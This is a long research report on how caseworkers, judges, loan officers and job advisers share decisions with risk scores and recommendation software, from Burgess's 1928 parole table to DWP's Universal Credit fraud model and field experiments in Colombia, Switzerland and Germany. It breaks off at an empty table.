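# Who really decides? Field evidence on people, software and organisations making decisions together

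## How a decision is shared between people, software and an organisation

Banks, courts, tax offices and welfare agencies use statistical software to help decide who gets a loan, whose benefit claim needs checking and who is released after an arrest. The software usually produces a risk score, a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of an outcome such as default, fraud or rearrest. In many of these systems an official still makes the final decision. Welfare offices call this official a caseworker, and this report uses the word for anyone who handles individual cases. A caseworker has discretion when the law allows more than one outcome. It is hard to tell from outside whether the caseworker judged the case or only confirmed an outcome that the software and the managers had already determined, partly because people make judgements at so many points before the file reaches the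 caseworker.

### One application, from form to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model screens the requests for fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes much of the decision process. Where DWP withholds details, a credit-card application can serve as the example instead, because the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how banks build and use their scores. It is part of a US bank supervisor's manual and includes text dating from March 2007.

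A decision begins with what goes into the record. DWP's model takes in live claim data, but somebody has to decide what each box on a form means. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people in and around US pretrial services, the agencies that report on arrested people before a bail hearing. Two officers in one Virginia agency used the same state scoring form but disagreed about the box for employment. One ticked it for anybody who worked 20 hours a week, taxed or not, while the other required 30 hours and ignored odd jobs. The same defendant could get a different score depending on which officer filled in the form.

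The next step is the prediction. DWP's model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. A bank has to choose what its model should predict. The FDIC notes that banks define a "bad" account differently, though for ordinary borrowers the definition normally includes payments 90 days late and debts the bank has written off. Applicants the bank turned down have no repayment history, so modellers make assumptions about how they would have behaved.

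A score leads to no action until someone sets a threshold, the value at which the suggested action changes. Bank managers set theirs by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad accounts, and some also set a middle range of scores that staff review by hand. At DWP, staff review requests that score above a threshold, according to Counsel, the barristers' magazine. The department's record does not include the threshold's value, and DWP withholds the model's architecture, its datasets and the scale of its use under the Freedom of Information Act.

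A DWP employee then reviews the high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee sees no score and is not told that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a randomised control group, so a request is not necessarily suspect just because the employee receives it. Amsterdam took the opposite approach with Smart Check, a model it piloted on benefit applications from April to July 2023. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check was designed to show the caseworker which data had led to the label "worth investigating". The model copied an existing step. Lighthouse Reports found that in this step, staff checked applications for mistakes and passed the worrying ones to an investigator.

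A human always decides on the requests that the model refers, which DWP calls the ultimate safeguard. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the fairness assessment DWP published in July 2025, compares those requests with others that the department approves automatically. If no fraud control picks out a request, people last exercised judgement when they designed the controls and chose the threshold.

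These decisions also involve supervisors, who need a way to measure how well the system works. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment. On that measure, the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection. The same measure also showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups at equivalent rates once referred. For some age groups, the model made more referrals but staff refused payment less often. DWP decided to retrain the model. Because the measure treats the employee's refusal as the truth, a mistake that model and staff share would count as a success. Lenders monitor overrides, which are human decisions that depart from what the system proposes. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign that the score and the lender's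 own policy do not match, and warns that inconsistent ones may amount to unlawful discrimination.

Last, the applicant may object. DWP states that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the standard way, with no separate process for the model. Whoever hears an appeal can only examine what the organisation has kept. Amsterdam stores the calculations of another of its benefit algorithms for three months because applicants have six weeks to object, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. European Union member states must apply a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). It lets people ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means, though Mondaq notes that the creditor reviews its own decision.

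### Prediction and recommendation

People tend to use the word "algorithm" for both predictions and recommendations. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, and a recommendation is a proposed action. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold or rule, which people choose. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that the same scores can support different policies. Kentucky's pretrial officers scored arrested people on a scale from 0 to 24 points. From June 2011, the state recommended release without money bail for everybody below 14 points, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges were granting such release in 32 per cent of cases at the time. A threshold of 4 would have matched what judges already did, and a threshold of 2 would have recommended release less often than they granted it.

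Albright sorts decision systems into four arrangements, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

1. No algorithm. The official decides without any score.
2. Prediction only. The official sees a score or risk level and makes of it what he or she likes.
3. Prediction with recommendation. The official also sees a proposed action and may depart from it.
4. Binding rule. The score and the threshold settle the outcome.

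Moving from the second arrangement to the third may change an official's decisions even if the official already knew the score and so gains no information. Albright's explanation, which her Kentucky results support, is that officials worry about blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime answers for it alone, unless she followed the state's recommendation and can point to the state. Riley heard the same worry from pretrial officers. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was auto-generated and was nobody's professional opinion. An officer elsewhere, faced with a recommendation to release a man charged with rape, preferred to advise against bail and "let the judge override me".

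DWP's system does not fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. The employee who reviews a request works under something like the first, seeing no score or proposed action, but the model has largely selected which cases they review. For a claimant whose request passes every control, the arrangement is closer to the fourth.

### What a 5 per cent override rate means

Offices often report how frequently staff override the system, but that figure can mislead as a measure of who decides. In an invented example, a benefit office receives 1,000 applications, and its model flags 200 and recommends refusing them. Caseworkers override 10 of the flags and pay those applicants, an override rate of 5 per cent.

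The missing figure, D, is the number of the 200 cases that the caseworkers would have paid had they seen no flag. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. If all ten overrides are among the D cases, reliance is (D − 10) / D. Three offices with the same 5 per cent override rate could therefore have quite different levels of reliance.

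| What is going on | Flags staff would have rejected unaided (D) | Flags staff still think wrong after seeing them | Overrides | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Automation bias | 60 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| Penalty for disagreeing | 60 | 60 | 10 | 83% |

In the office with real agreement, staff and model would have refused the same 190 people independently, and the flag changed nothing.

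Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as refusing a flagged applicant whose papers are in order, and errors of omission, such as paying an unflagged applicant whose papers plainly are not. An override rate calculated only on flagged cases misses the errors of omission, because they occur among the other 800 cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, so the bias need not come from laziness. Rubber-stamping, which is formal approval without examination of the case, can look identical in the records, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic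 decision-making* (2025) observes that the reviewer may simply lack the time, context or skill to do more.

In the third office, the caseworkers still have their own opinions but act against them. Under Virginia's guidelines, pretrial officers should override no more than 15 per cent of recommendations, and they must justify each formal override in writing. State officials questioned one officer who often overrode recommendations, though they never sanctioned him. Riley also found officers getting round the rules. When a defendant was close to a different recommendation, one officer would change the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the result changed, and sometimes kept the new entries. If caseworkers in the invented office had done that for 15 applicants before any flag appeared, they would have departed from the model in 25 of 215 cases, or about 12 per cent, but the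 register would still show 5 per cent.

To tell the three offices apart, a researcher could first have caseworkers record their own view of a sample of files before the flag appears. This gives D directly and separates the first row of the table from the other two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, along with written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing and audits of a sample of agreements. To separate the second row from the third, the researcher could ask caseworkers in confidence what they think after seeing the flag, or lift the cap and the paperwork in some teams and watch whether the override rate jumps, which would mean the penalty had been holding it down.

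None of this shows whether the refusals were right, since staff and model may agree on a mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sorts disputed cases by whether the person or the AI was correct, as well as by whether the person gave way. An office can test for correctness by planting errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of people programming with an AI agent, did this and separately measured how careful participants thought they had been, what checking they visibly did, and whether they fixed the planted defect. Occasionally a software fault introduces errors that researchers can study. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline whose software had displayed wrong scores.

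More overrides would not necessarily be better, either. The case for letting people depart from a model is that they may have private information that the model lacks, such as a letter from an employer that never reached the database. But people use such information clumsily. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which participants took a roughly constant weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's. Someone who always gives the algorithm 70 per cent of the weight follows it too closely when she knows something decisive and strays too far when she knows nothing extra. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error. DWP's blind referrals keep a score from swaying the employee, but they also rule out that remedy.

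### How researchers look inside

Observation and interviews can reveal what staff do off the record. Nobody could have detected the changes to employment entries from the database, which holds only the final version. But Riley's 74 interviews and visits to eight jurisdictions cannot establish how common the practice is or how many people stayed in jail because of it. People who agree to talk may also differ from those who do not.

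Administrative records, by contrast, cover many decisions but leave out some details of how they were made. Albright worked with about 131,000 bail decisions, enough to detect modest shifts in behaviour. Her records did not show what the pretrial officer and the judge said on the telephone. They also held only the risk level, not the points behind it, so she had to rebuild the points from their components. Some outcomes are recorded for only some decisions. A bank's records, for example, show defaults only on loans that it granted.

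To learn what effect a score or recommendation has, a researcher needs a comparison. A natural experiment provides one when a rule changes for some cases and not others, as Kentucky's did for people below 14 points. However, anything else that changed at the same time can distort the comparison. The same Kentucky law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to drop those offences from her data. A randomised trial avoids most of this problem by selecting at random which cases come with a score or which officials see it. It measures the average effect in an agency that was willing to take part, but often reveals little about why the effect arose. DWP's control group also uses random selection, but it shows only how often staff refuse randomly chosen requests, not what they would do if they could see the score.

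Official inquiries can get figures and documents that outsiders cannot. After questions from MPs, DWP's top civil servant disclosed that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the advances model over three years, saving under £5 million directly (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). These were the first public figures on the model's effect. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, visited the department and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). That assurance rests on what DWP chose to share, and it does not explain why non-UK nationals were referred more often, since other details of a claim can stand in for nationality. Inquiries that follow a scandal examine systems that failed, so they give little idea of how many similar systems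 did not.

A large share of the research on people and algorithms comes from experiments with volunteers rather than from any of these. The advantage is that the experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can ask for a first judgement before showing the advice, which makes D easy to obtain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used novices, and the other two used people with experience of the field or of AI. A volunteer judging invented loan files for an hour has no backlog and no supervisor counting overrides. Nobody will blame her if the borrower defaults, and everything she knows about the applicant is usually on the screen, so she has little private information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of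 automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An experiment with volunteers changes all three at once, so a reliance rate measured there may be too high or too low for a benefit office, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment alone.

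## Prediction tables, credit scorecards and benefit computers, 1928–2002

### Burgess's parole table

A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends, so it has to guess how the prisoner will behave outside. In the early 1920s S. B. Warner, a professor, studied how the Massachusetts board made that guess. *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, 1974) lists the considerations he found. Members looked at a man's conduct in prison, whether a home and a job were waiting for him, his appearance in the interview and whether they thought he had reformed. Warner found little support for many of the board's assumptions when he compared them with what had happened to released men. For example, the board held a sex offence against a prisoner, although sexual offenders did better on parole than most other groups.

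The sociologist Ernest Burgess offered parole boards a points score to use in place of such impressions, in a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. He took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and noted 21 facts about each, such as the type of offence, the man's age and the number of previous offences. A man got one point for each favourable fact. The board could then look up how earlier men with a similar total had behaved. Of those with the fewest points, 76 per cent had violated their parole, against 1.5 per cent of those with the most.

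Burgess also had a political reason for wanting a better method. The public disliked parole, and in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* he described the average man as "doubtful, critical, hostile" towards it.

His table had the same gap as a bank's default records, since it covered only men the board had already chosen to release. In an early journal editorial, Gault reported that New Jersey had adopted the prediction system and that Minnesota was using it informally with an error of only two per cent. That figure is suspect because, according to Gottfredson and colleagues, researchers never checked most such tables on prisoners other than those used to build them. By 1974 few boards used the tables to decide individual cases.

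### Meehl and the broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, turned the choice between the board member and the table into a general research question. In his 1954 book he compared clinical prediction, in which an expert mentally weighs the facts about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with putting this comparison at the centre of applied psychology.

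Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same kind of case, and they favoured the statistical one. In one, psychiatric staff and a formula each predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula did much better, even though its inputs were rather vague impressions of the sort psychiatrists form every day. The staff could apparently observe useful things about a patient and still combine them badly. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies and estimated that at most 5 per cent favoured the clinician. These studies measure the accuracy of forecasts, but a parole board also has to decide how much punishment an offence deserves, which cannot be determined by forecasting.

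Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg, that person should ignore the formula. The broken leg is information the formula doesn't include, and it is certain and almost settles the question. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely had such clear information, so they were rarely justified in setting a valid prediction aside.

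Some arithmetic shows why he was so strict. If a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, a clinician who reverses 20 of its predictions at random will, on average, spoil 16 correct ones and repair 4 wrong ones, reducing accuracy to 68 per cent. Reversals only help if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks. A real broken leg easily meets that standard, but a bad feeling about someone in an interview may not.

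### The federal parole grid

The US Board of Parole decided when federal prisoners could leave prison. In the early 1970s newspapers and members of Congress attacked it as secretive and arbitrary. Its chairman, Maurice Sigler, conceded that the Board did not know how it weighed one fact against another, such as a good military record against a history of drinking.

The Board had asked researchers to study its decisions. Its members had little faith in prediction tables, and when Gottfredson and colleagues asked them to rate 101 items of information, a statistical prediction ranked 68th. The researchers also gave groups of parole officials the same invented cases with different risk scores attached. The officials considered the scores of little use, but the average time they would have held a prisoner appeared to shift with the score.

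The researchers then worked out the Board's unwritten policy from its behaviour. Members rated their cases on several scales, and two ratings, the severity of the offence and the prisoner's prospects on parole, predicted fairly accurately how long the Board would make the prisoner wait. The researchers turned these into a grid of six severity levels by four risk levels. Each cell held what Beck and Hoffman, in *Reliability in Guideline Application*, call the customary range of months to be served. The first ranges came from the Board's decisions over the previous two years. For instance, a prisoner who had committed an unplanned theft and had very good prospects could expect to serve 8 to 12 months.

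From October 1972 the Board tried the grid in five prisons in the Northeast. Two hearing examiners interviewed the prisoner, rated the severity of the offence and added up a "salient factor score", on which a high score meant good prospects. The score was a descendant of Burgess's table, and its early version had nine items and a maximum of 11 points. The examiners then found the matching cell in the grid, considered the prisoner's conduct and release plans, and recommended a date. If they wanted a date outside the range, they had to write down which features of the case justified it. The Board planned to review these cases every six months so that it could change the grid if the same reason kept recurring.

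This was an early example of what Albright calls prediction with recommendation. The Board soon extended the system to all federal parole decisions. In 1976 Congress required the Board to use explicit guidelines and to have "good cause" for decisions outside them. It also renamed the Board the Parole Commission.

The available figures do not reliably show how often examiners used their power to depart from the guidelines. Gottfredson and colleagues gave no rate for the pilot, and later federal statistics defined departures narrowly. They counted a refusal of parole as within the guidelines when the person's sentence would end before the bottom of the range anyway. The evidence is clearer for the District of Columbia's separate parole board, which had its own point system. The federal Commission found departures in more than half of a random sample of 100 of the board's cases from 1997. The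 board had mostly held people longer because something in their record suggested a risk of violence. The Commission responded by including these common reasons for departure in the score.

The departure rate also does not measure the judgement used to choose the cell. In *Federal Parole Practices* (1982), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined probation officers' reports on 342 offenders. It found that 42 per cent of the reports lacked the detail needed to apply the guidelines properly, so the Commission had to find the facts elsewhere or decide without them. Examiners could also rate an offence as more serious than the one the offender was convicted of if the file described worse conduct, and courts upheld this practice.

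Other officials had influence too. The Commission's National Appeals Board reversed about 27 per cent of regional commissioners' decisions between 1978 and 1980, and about 60 per cent in a set of 200 appealed cases that GAO reviewed. GAO found no sign that the regional commissioners had misapplied the guidelines or judged unsoundly in those 200 cases. Some judges set sentences with the guidelines in mind. In *Geraghty v. United States Parole Com'n* (1982), the court recounts that a judge had shortened a man's sentence because the guidelines would have kept him in prison until it expired. The Commission had declined to depart from the guidelines for him.

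### How a credit scorecard works

Lenders adopted the same basic method. The US firm Fair, Isaac began selling credit scorecards in the late 1950s. A scorecard gives points for an applicant's answers and, unlike Burgess's table, gives more points for answers that better separate good borrowers from bad ones.

A hypothetical lender has records of 1,100 past loans, of which 1,000 went well and 100 went bad. It sets a score of 100 points for this average ratio of 10 good loans to each bad one, and adds 20 points each time the ratio doubles. Borrowers who had spent at least five years in their job had 20 good loans for each bad one, twice the average, so applicants who report at least five years in their job get 20 extra points.

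| Answer | Good loans | Bad loans | Good loans per bad loan | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more in current job | 400 | 20 | 20 | +20 |
| Less than five years | 600 | 80 | 7.5 | −8 |
| Owns home | 350 | 25 | 14 | +10 |
| Rents | 650 | 75 | 8.7 | −4 |
| No missed payments | 850 | 60 | 14.2 | +10 |
| Missed payments | 150 | 40 | 3.75 | −28 |

A tenant who started a new job last year and has never missed a payment scores 100 − 8 − 4 + 10 = 98. If the lender earns £100 on a good loan and loses £1,400 on a bad one, it needs 14 good loans to cover each bad one, which corresponds to a threshold score of about 110. The lender would therefore refuse this applicant.

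Simply adding up points can partly count the same thing twice, for example if homeowners also tend to stay in their jobs. Modellers usually deal with this by estimating all the weights together. This does not always help when the records are poor, and Gottfredson and colleagues concluded from their parole files that adding up unweighted items might predict better in practice than more sophisticated methods.

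The scorecard changed the purpose of a lender's interview. A loan officer who decides by judgement can ask whatever seems useful and form a view of the applicant's character. With a scorecard, the officer mainly has to obtain and check a fixed set of answers, and the form has no place for an impression of honesty. Lenders call such impressions soft information, as opposed to hard information like a payment record. If the tenant in the example changed jobs because a competitor offered twice the salary, the card still deducts 8 points. The officer can ask for an override, or can count 12 years in the same trade as "current job", which raises the score from 98 to 126 and turns a refusal into an approval without any override appearing in the records. Researchers later found loan officers manipulating scores in much this way.

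### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Like loan officers, public employees such as welfare workers and police officers deal with people directly and have substantial discretion, in their case over benefits or penalties. Lipsky (1980), an American political scientist, called these employees street-level bureaucrats and argued that they make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature may promise help to everyone who qualifies, but overworked staff have to decide which cases to examine closely and how to read unclear rules. The routines they develop to cope with this pressure determine what citizens actually receive. Lipsky thought that some of this discretion could never be eliminated from social welfare work.

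Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that software had largely replaced the discretion of front-line officials in some large agencies. Their evidence came from two Dutch organisations, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

The old student grants office fitted Lipsky's description well. Officials decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

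Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Each automated step required the step before it to become more uniform. Standard letters, for example, required standard categories of decision, which required standard questions on the form. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in great detail, and from then on staff typed in the forms while the computer calculated and printed the result. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. By the late 1990s applicants were increasingly entering their own data and the agency was taking income figures from the tax authorities, so it needed fewer typists as well.

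Traffic fines changed more suddenly. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver used to choose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver refused to pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection system. After that, a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and the system sent a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer allowed this.

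They described this as a movement through three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers decide and computers keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases, but software guides them through each one. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and the important employees are the system's designers and the lawyers who work with them.

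Those designers and lawyers have discretion because a statute rarely defines its terms precisely enough for a computer. They have to choose a definition, which then applies to every case, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule affects only the people on his or her own list. The algorithm of the Dutch student finance system, for example, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis saw this as a problem of democratic control, since parliament had never openly debated the shift. They proposed that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees and offer citizens a way to plead hardship.

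### Do computers remove discretion?

One objection to this account is that staff keep discretion over work that a computer cannot do, especially collecting facts and handling exceptions. Even if a rule about students whose parents refuse to support them is clear, somebody still has to establish that the parents have refused. The parole grid supports the objection, since examiners followed a fixed table but had some latitude in choosing the severity rating. Riley's interviews also support it, since two Virginia officers filled in the same employment box differently.

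The objection is weaker against the two Dutch agencies. A camera measured speed without interpreting it, and the grants system received income figures from the tax office without a grants official handling them. The police still chose where to put the cameras, and tax officials could still decide what counted as income. A person considered exceptions only when a citizen complained. Bovens and Zouridis say that such appeals were rare in traffic cases, so the remaining discretion helped only the few who appealed.

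Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the kind of work. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They also thought that if-then laws were much easier to automate than laws that tell an official to weigh several interests. Their two cases cannot show how much effect computers had on their own, because the government also rewrote the law in both. A law that fixes the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast removes the official's choice even without a computer.

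There was little direct evidence on whether the decisions themselves improved. Bovens and Zouridis cited a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies legal rules to the facts of a case, supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of a decision. Officials were supposed to supply the rest, but they relied too heavily on the program. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level office, where a person and a computer share the case, might be constitutionally the worst of the three arrangements.

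## Loan officers and job advisers who kept the last word, 2000–2015

By the early 2000s most government offices had networked computers, so an agency could cheaply show a prediction to the person handling a case. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, describe two reasons to do this in job centres. A prediction could give caseworkers information they lacked, and it could bring their choices closer to what the government wanted. Both benefits depend on staff using the prediction. Researchers could test whether they did at lenders and job centres, where staff's freedom to depart from the software varied widely.

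### Reading the file and telephoning the borrower

Whether a score would help depends partly on how well staff already use the information they have. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied this at a large Chinese lender that had no score. The lender made unsecured loans averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000) to small businesses. Field employees collected accounts and bank statements, and a computer assigned each file at random to a loan officer at headquarters, who read it and could phone the borrower with questions. Borrowers all paid about the same interest rate, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend.

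Liu could see all the hard information the officers saw. The data covered more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015, and Liu kept the 28 officers who had each approved at least 500 applicants. Random assignment gave these officers similar borrowers on average, so differences between their decisions came from the officers themselves.

Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the files and tested it on loans left out of the training data. In a simulation, giving the larger loans to the borrowers with the best predictions raised the lender's profit by at least 38 per cent, but nobody observed how those borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size. Liu also found weaknesses in how officers read the files. In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, while officers used between 25 and 56. Strikingly bad figures in the accounts were more common among borrowers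 who defaulted (28.1 per cent) than among those who did not (15.8 per cent), but officers cut the loans of borrowers who had them by more than the risk justified.

Soft information is harder to study because it is not in the file. Liu therefore built another model for each officer, which predicted that officer's own decisions from the hard information. Suppose the model expects an officer to lend 50,000 yuan and she lends 70,000. The extra 20,000 may reflect something she heard on the telephone. It could also reflect her mood, or a way of reading the accounts that the model failed to copy. Liu found that these gaps strongly predicted how the loans turned out, which they would not do if they reflected mood alone.

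Officers also gathered more soft information when the accounts contained a striking figure. A sudden jump in cash flow might mean the business is growing or might be noise, and a phone call can help the officer find out which. The officers' attention to unusual figures therefore made them worse at judging the accounts but helped them decide which borrowers to question.

A score might have helped this lender make better use of the file, but it might also have led officers to stop making calls. Liu's data could not show which effect would be larger. Lenders later ran experiments on how much of the decision to leave to their officers.

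### Credit committees in Colombia

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested the effect of introducing a score at BancaMia, a Colombian bank where soft information mattered a great deal. The bank lends to very small firms that have no audited accounts. To estimate a restaurant's sales, a loan officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the price of a meal. Paravisini and Schoar treat this estimate as soft information, even though it is a number, because it is difficult for anyone except that officer to verify. The new score used information already in the application file, such as the owner's age and record of late payments, and the officer's impressions of how well the owner knew the business.

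A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists made the lending decision. Officers had already screened out weak applicants, so committees rejected almost nobody and mainly decided how much to lend. If they could not agree, they sent the officer back for more information or referred the case to a regional manager, whose basic wage was at least four times a loan officer's.

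The experiment ran for four months in eight branches and covered 1,421 applications. When a committee opened a file, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to choose one of three procedures:

- In 335 cases the committee decided without a score.
- In 563 cases it saw the score from the start.
- In 523 cases it made an interim decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

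Committees without a score reached a decision in 89 per cent of cases. The score raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths. With the score, committees also spent about 46 seconds more on each application, on top of an average of 4 minutes 41 seconds. The extra time went mostly to the applications that took longest anyway, so the score did not simply save the committees work.

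Three-quarters of the increase in decisions came from committees knowing that they would see a score, rather than from the information in it. In the group that made interim decisions, committees reached a decision 3.9 percentage points more often than the control group before they saw the score, and 5.2 points more often afterwards. They almost never changed an interim decision after seeing the score.

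Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score gave committee members a reason to make better use of what they already knew, but they could not establish exactly what that reason was. Members may have wanted to look like good judges of credit, or they may have felt safer making a difficult decision with a score to point to afterwards, much like the Kentucky judges whom Albright studied. Pay was not the reason, because bonuses depended on the branch's loans and how well borrowers repaid them, whether the committee or the regional manager had approved the loan. Committees may also have found it easier to commit themselves when the interim decision was not final, though one might then expect them to have revised more of these decisions.

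The evidence that decisions got better is less clear. The randomised comparison showed no detectable change in loan sizes or defaults, but it may have missed some effects because committees seem to have learned to guess the score from the file. In the first month, committees with a score were about 8 percentage points more likely to reach a decision than those without, but the gap was gone by the third month. Paravisini and Schoar therefore also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones outside the pilot. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the pilot branches, against a baseline of 9.5 per cent, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak evidence. The bank did save managers' time, and there was no sign that committees had started to ignore soft information in favour of the score.

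### Swiss job advisers

Job advisers in Switzerland can send an unemployed person on a computer course, a language course, a subsidised work placement or several other programmes, and can stop the person's benefit for refusing to go. Evaluations had found that many programmes had little or even a negative effect, and earlier research suggested that advisers matched people to programmes no better than random allocation would have. The government therefore paid for a pilot of a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, rather than only giving advisers a prediction.

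The tool used records of about 460,000 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each programme, it predicted how many months of stable employment a client would have in the next 12 months if they started it now. In one example, the prediction was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a course in job search. The adviser's screen showed in green the options that were statistically better than the rest, here no programme and computer training. The researchers suggested choosing a green option, but advisers could choose any option.

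Behncke and colleagues ran the pilot in 21 employment offices from May or June to December 2005. They randomly gave 146 advisers access to the tool and left 137 without it. They had already excluded advisers who said they did not want to take part, so the experiment did not include the most determined opponents.

Many of the remaining advisers made little use of the tool. Of the 142 who had access and were seeing clients, 21 never opened a prediction. Advisers looked at the predictions for only 37 per cent of the jobseekers in the treatment group, and in Geneva they hardly looked at all. Geneva was also running a separate profiling tool at the time, and Behncke and colleagues left Geneva out of most of their analysis.

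The low use would matter less if advisers had been choosing the recommended programmes anyway. To check this, the researchers also calculated recommendations for the control group's clients but kept them hidden. This let them measure how often advisers agreed with the tool without seeing its advice, which an ordinary override rate leaves out. In both groups, the programme chosen in the next 90 days matched the top recommendation for 12 per cent of jobseekers and one of the green options for 29 per cent. Advisers usually disagreed with the tool, whether or not they had access to it.

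Behncke and colleagues also found almost no sign that opening a prediction changed the choice of programme. They used the random assignment of advisers to estimate the effect, because advisers more often looked up people with repeated spells of unemployment. A direct comparison between clients whose predictions had been opened and other clients could therefore mislead. They also report no clear effect on employment, but give no figures. These results cannot show whether the recommendations were good, because advisers never followed them enough to test them.

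The Swiss advisers may have been overconfident, or worried that a later version of the tool would become compulsory. Canadian staff had seen a similar system as a threat to their jobs, and their resistance helped to stop it before any field trial. The Swiss advisers may also have disagreed with the tool's aim. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, about 40 per cent of advisers said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, and 35 per cent named lasting reintegration into work. Only 25 per cent named rapid reintegration, which Swiss law emphasises. An adviser who sends an isolated client on a course to meet people has a reason to ignore a prediction about months of employment.

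The United States had given advisers less discretion. From 1994 its states ranked new benefit claimants by their predicted chance of using up their benefits, and referred them to job-search services in that order until the places ran out. A Kentucky study that used random assignment estimated that referral shortened the time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. It does not show whether ranking was a better way to choose people than an adviser's judgement.

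### Entering the data again

A lender can stop staff from ignoring a score by making it binding. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a major European bank that did this for consumer loans. The bank was probably German, since it used scores from Schufa, a German credit bureau. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only hard information. The computer rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override it. But they typed in much of the information, including income and debts, and could change entries and request a new rating as often as they liked.

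Officers had a financial reason to do so. They could earn a bonus of up to 25 per cent of their salary, based on the number and terms of the loans they made and not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving the rating of an approved loan by one step. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

One application for a €4,000 loan, from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, shows how this worked. The cut-off was then 11.

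| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
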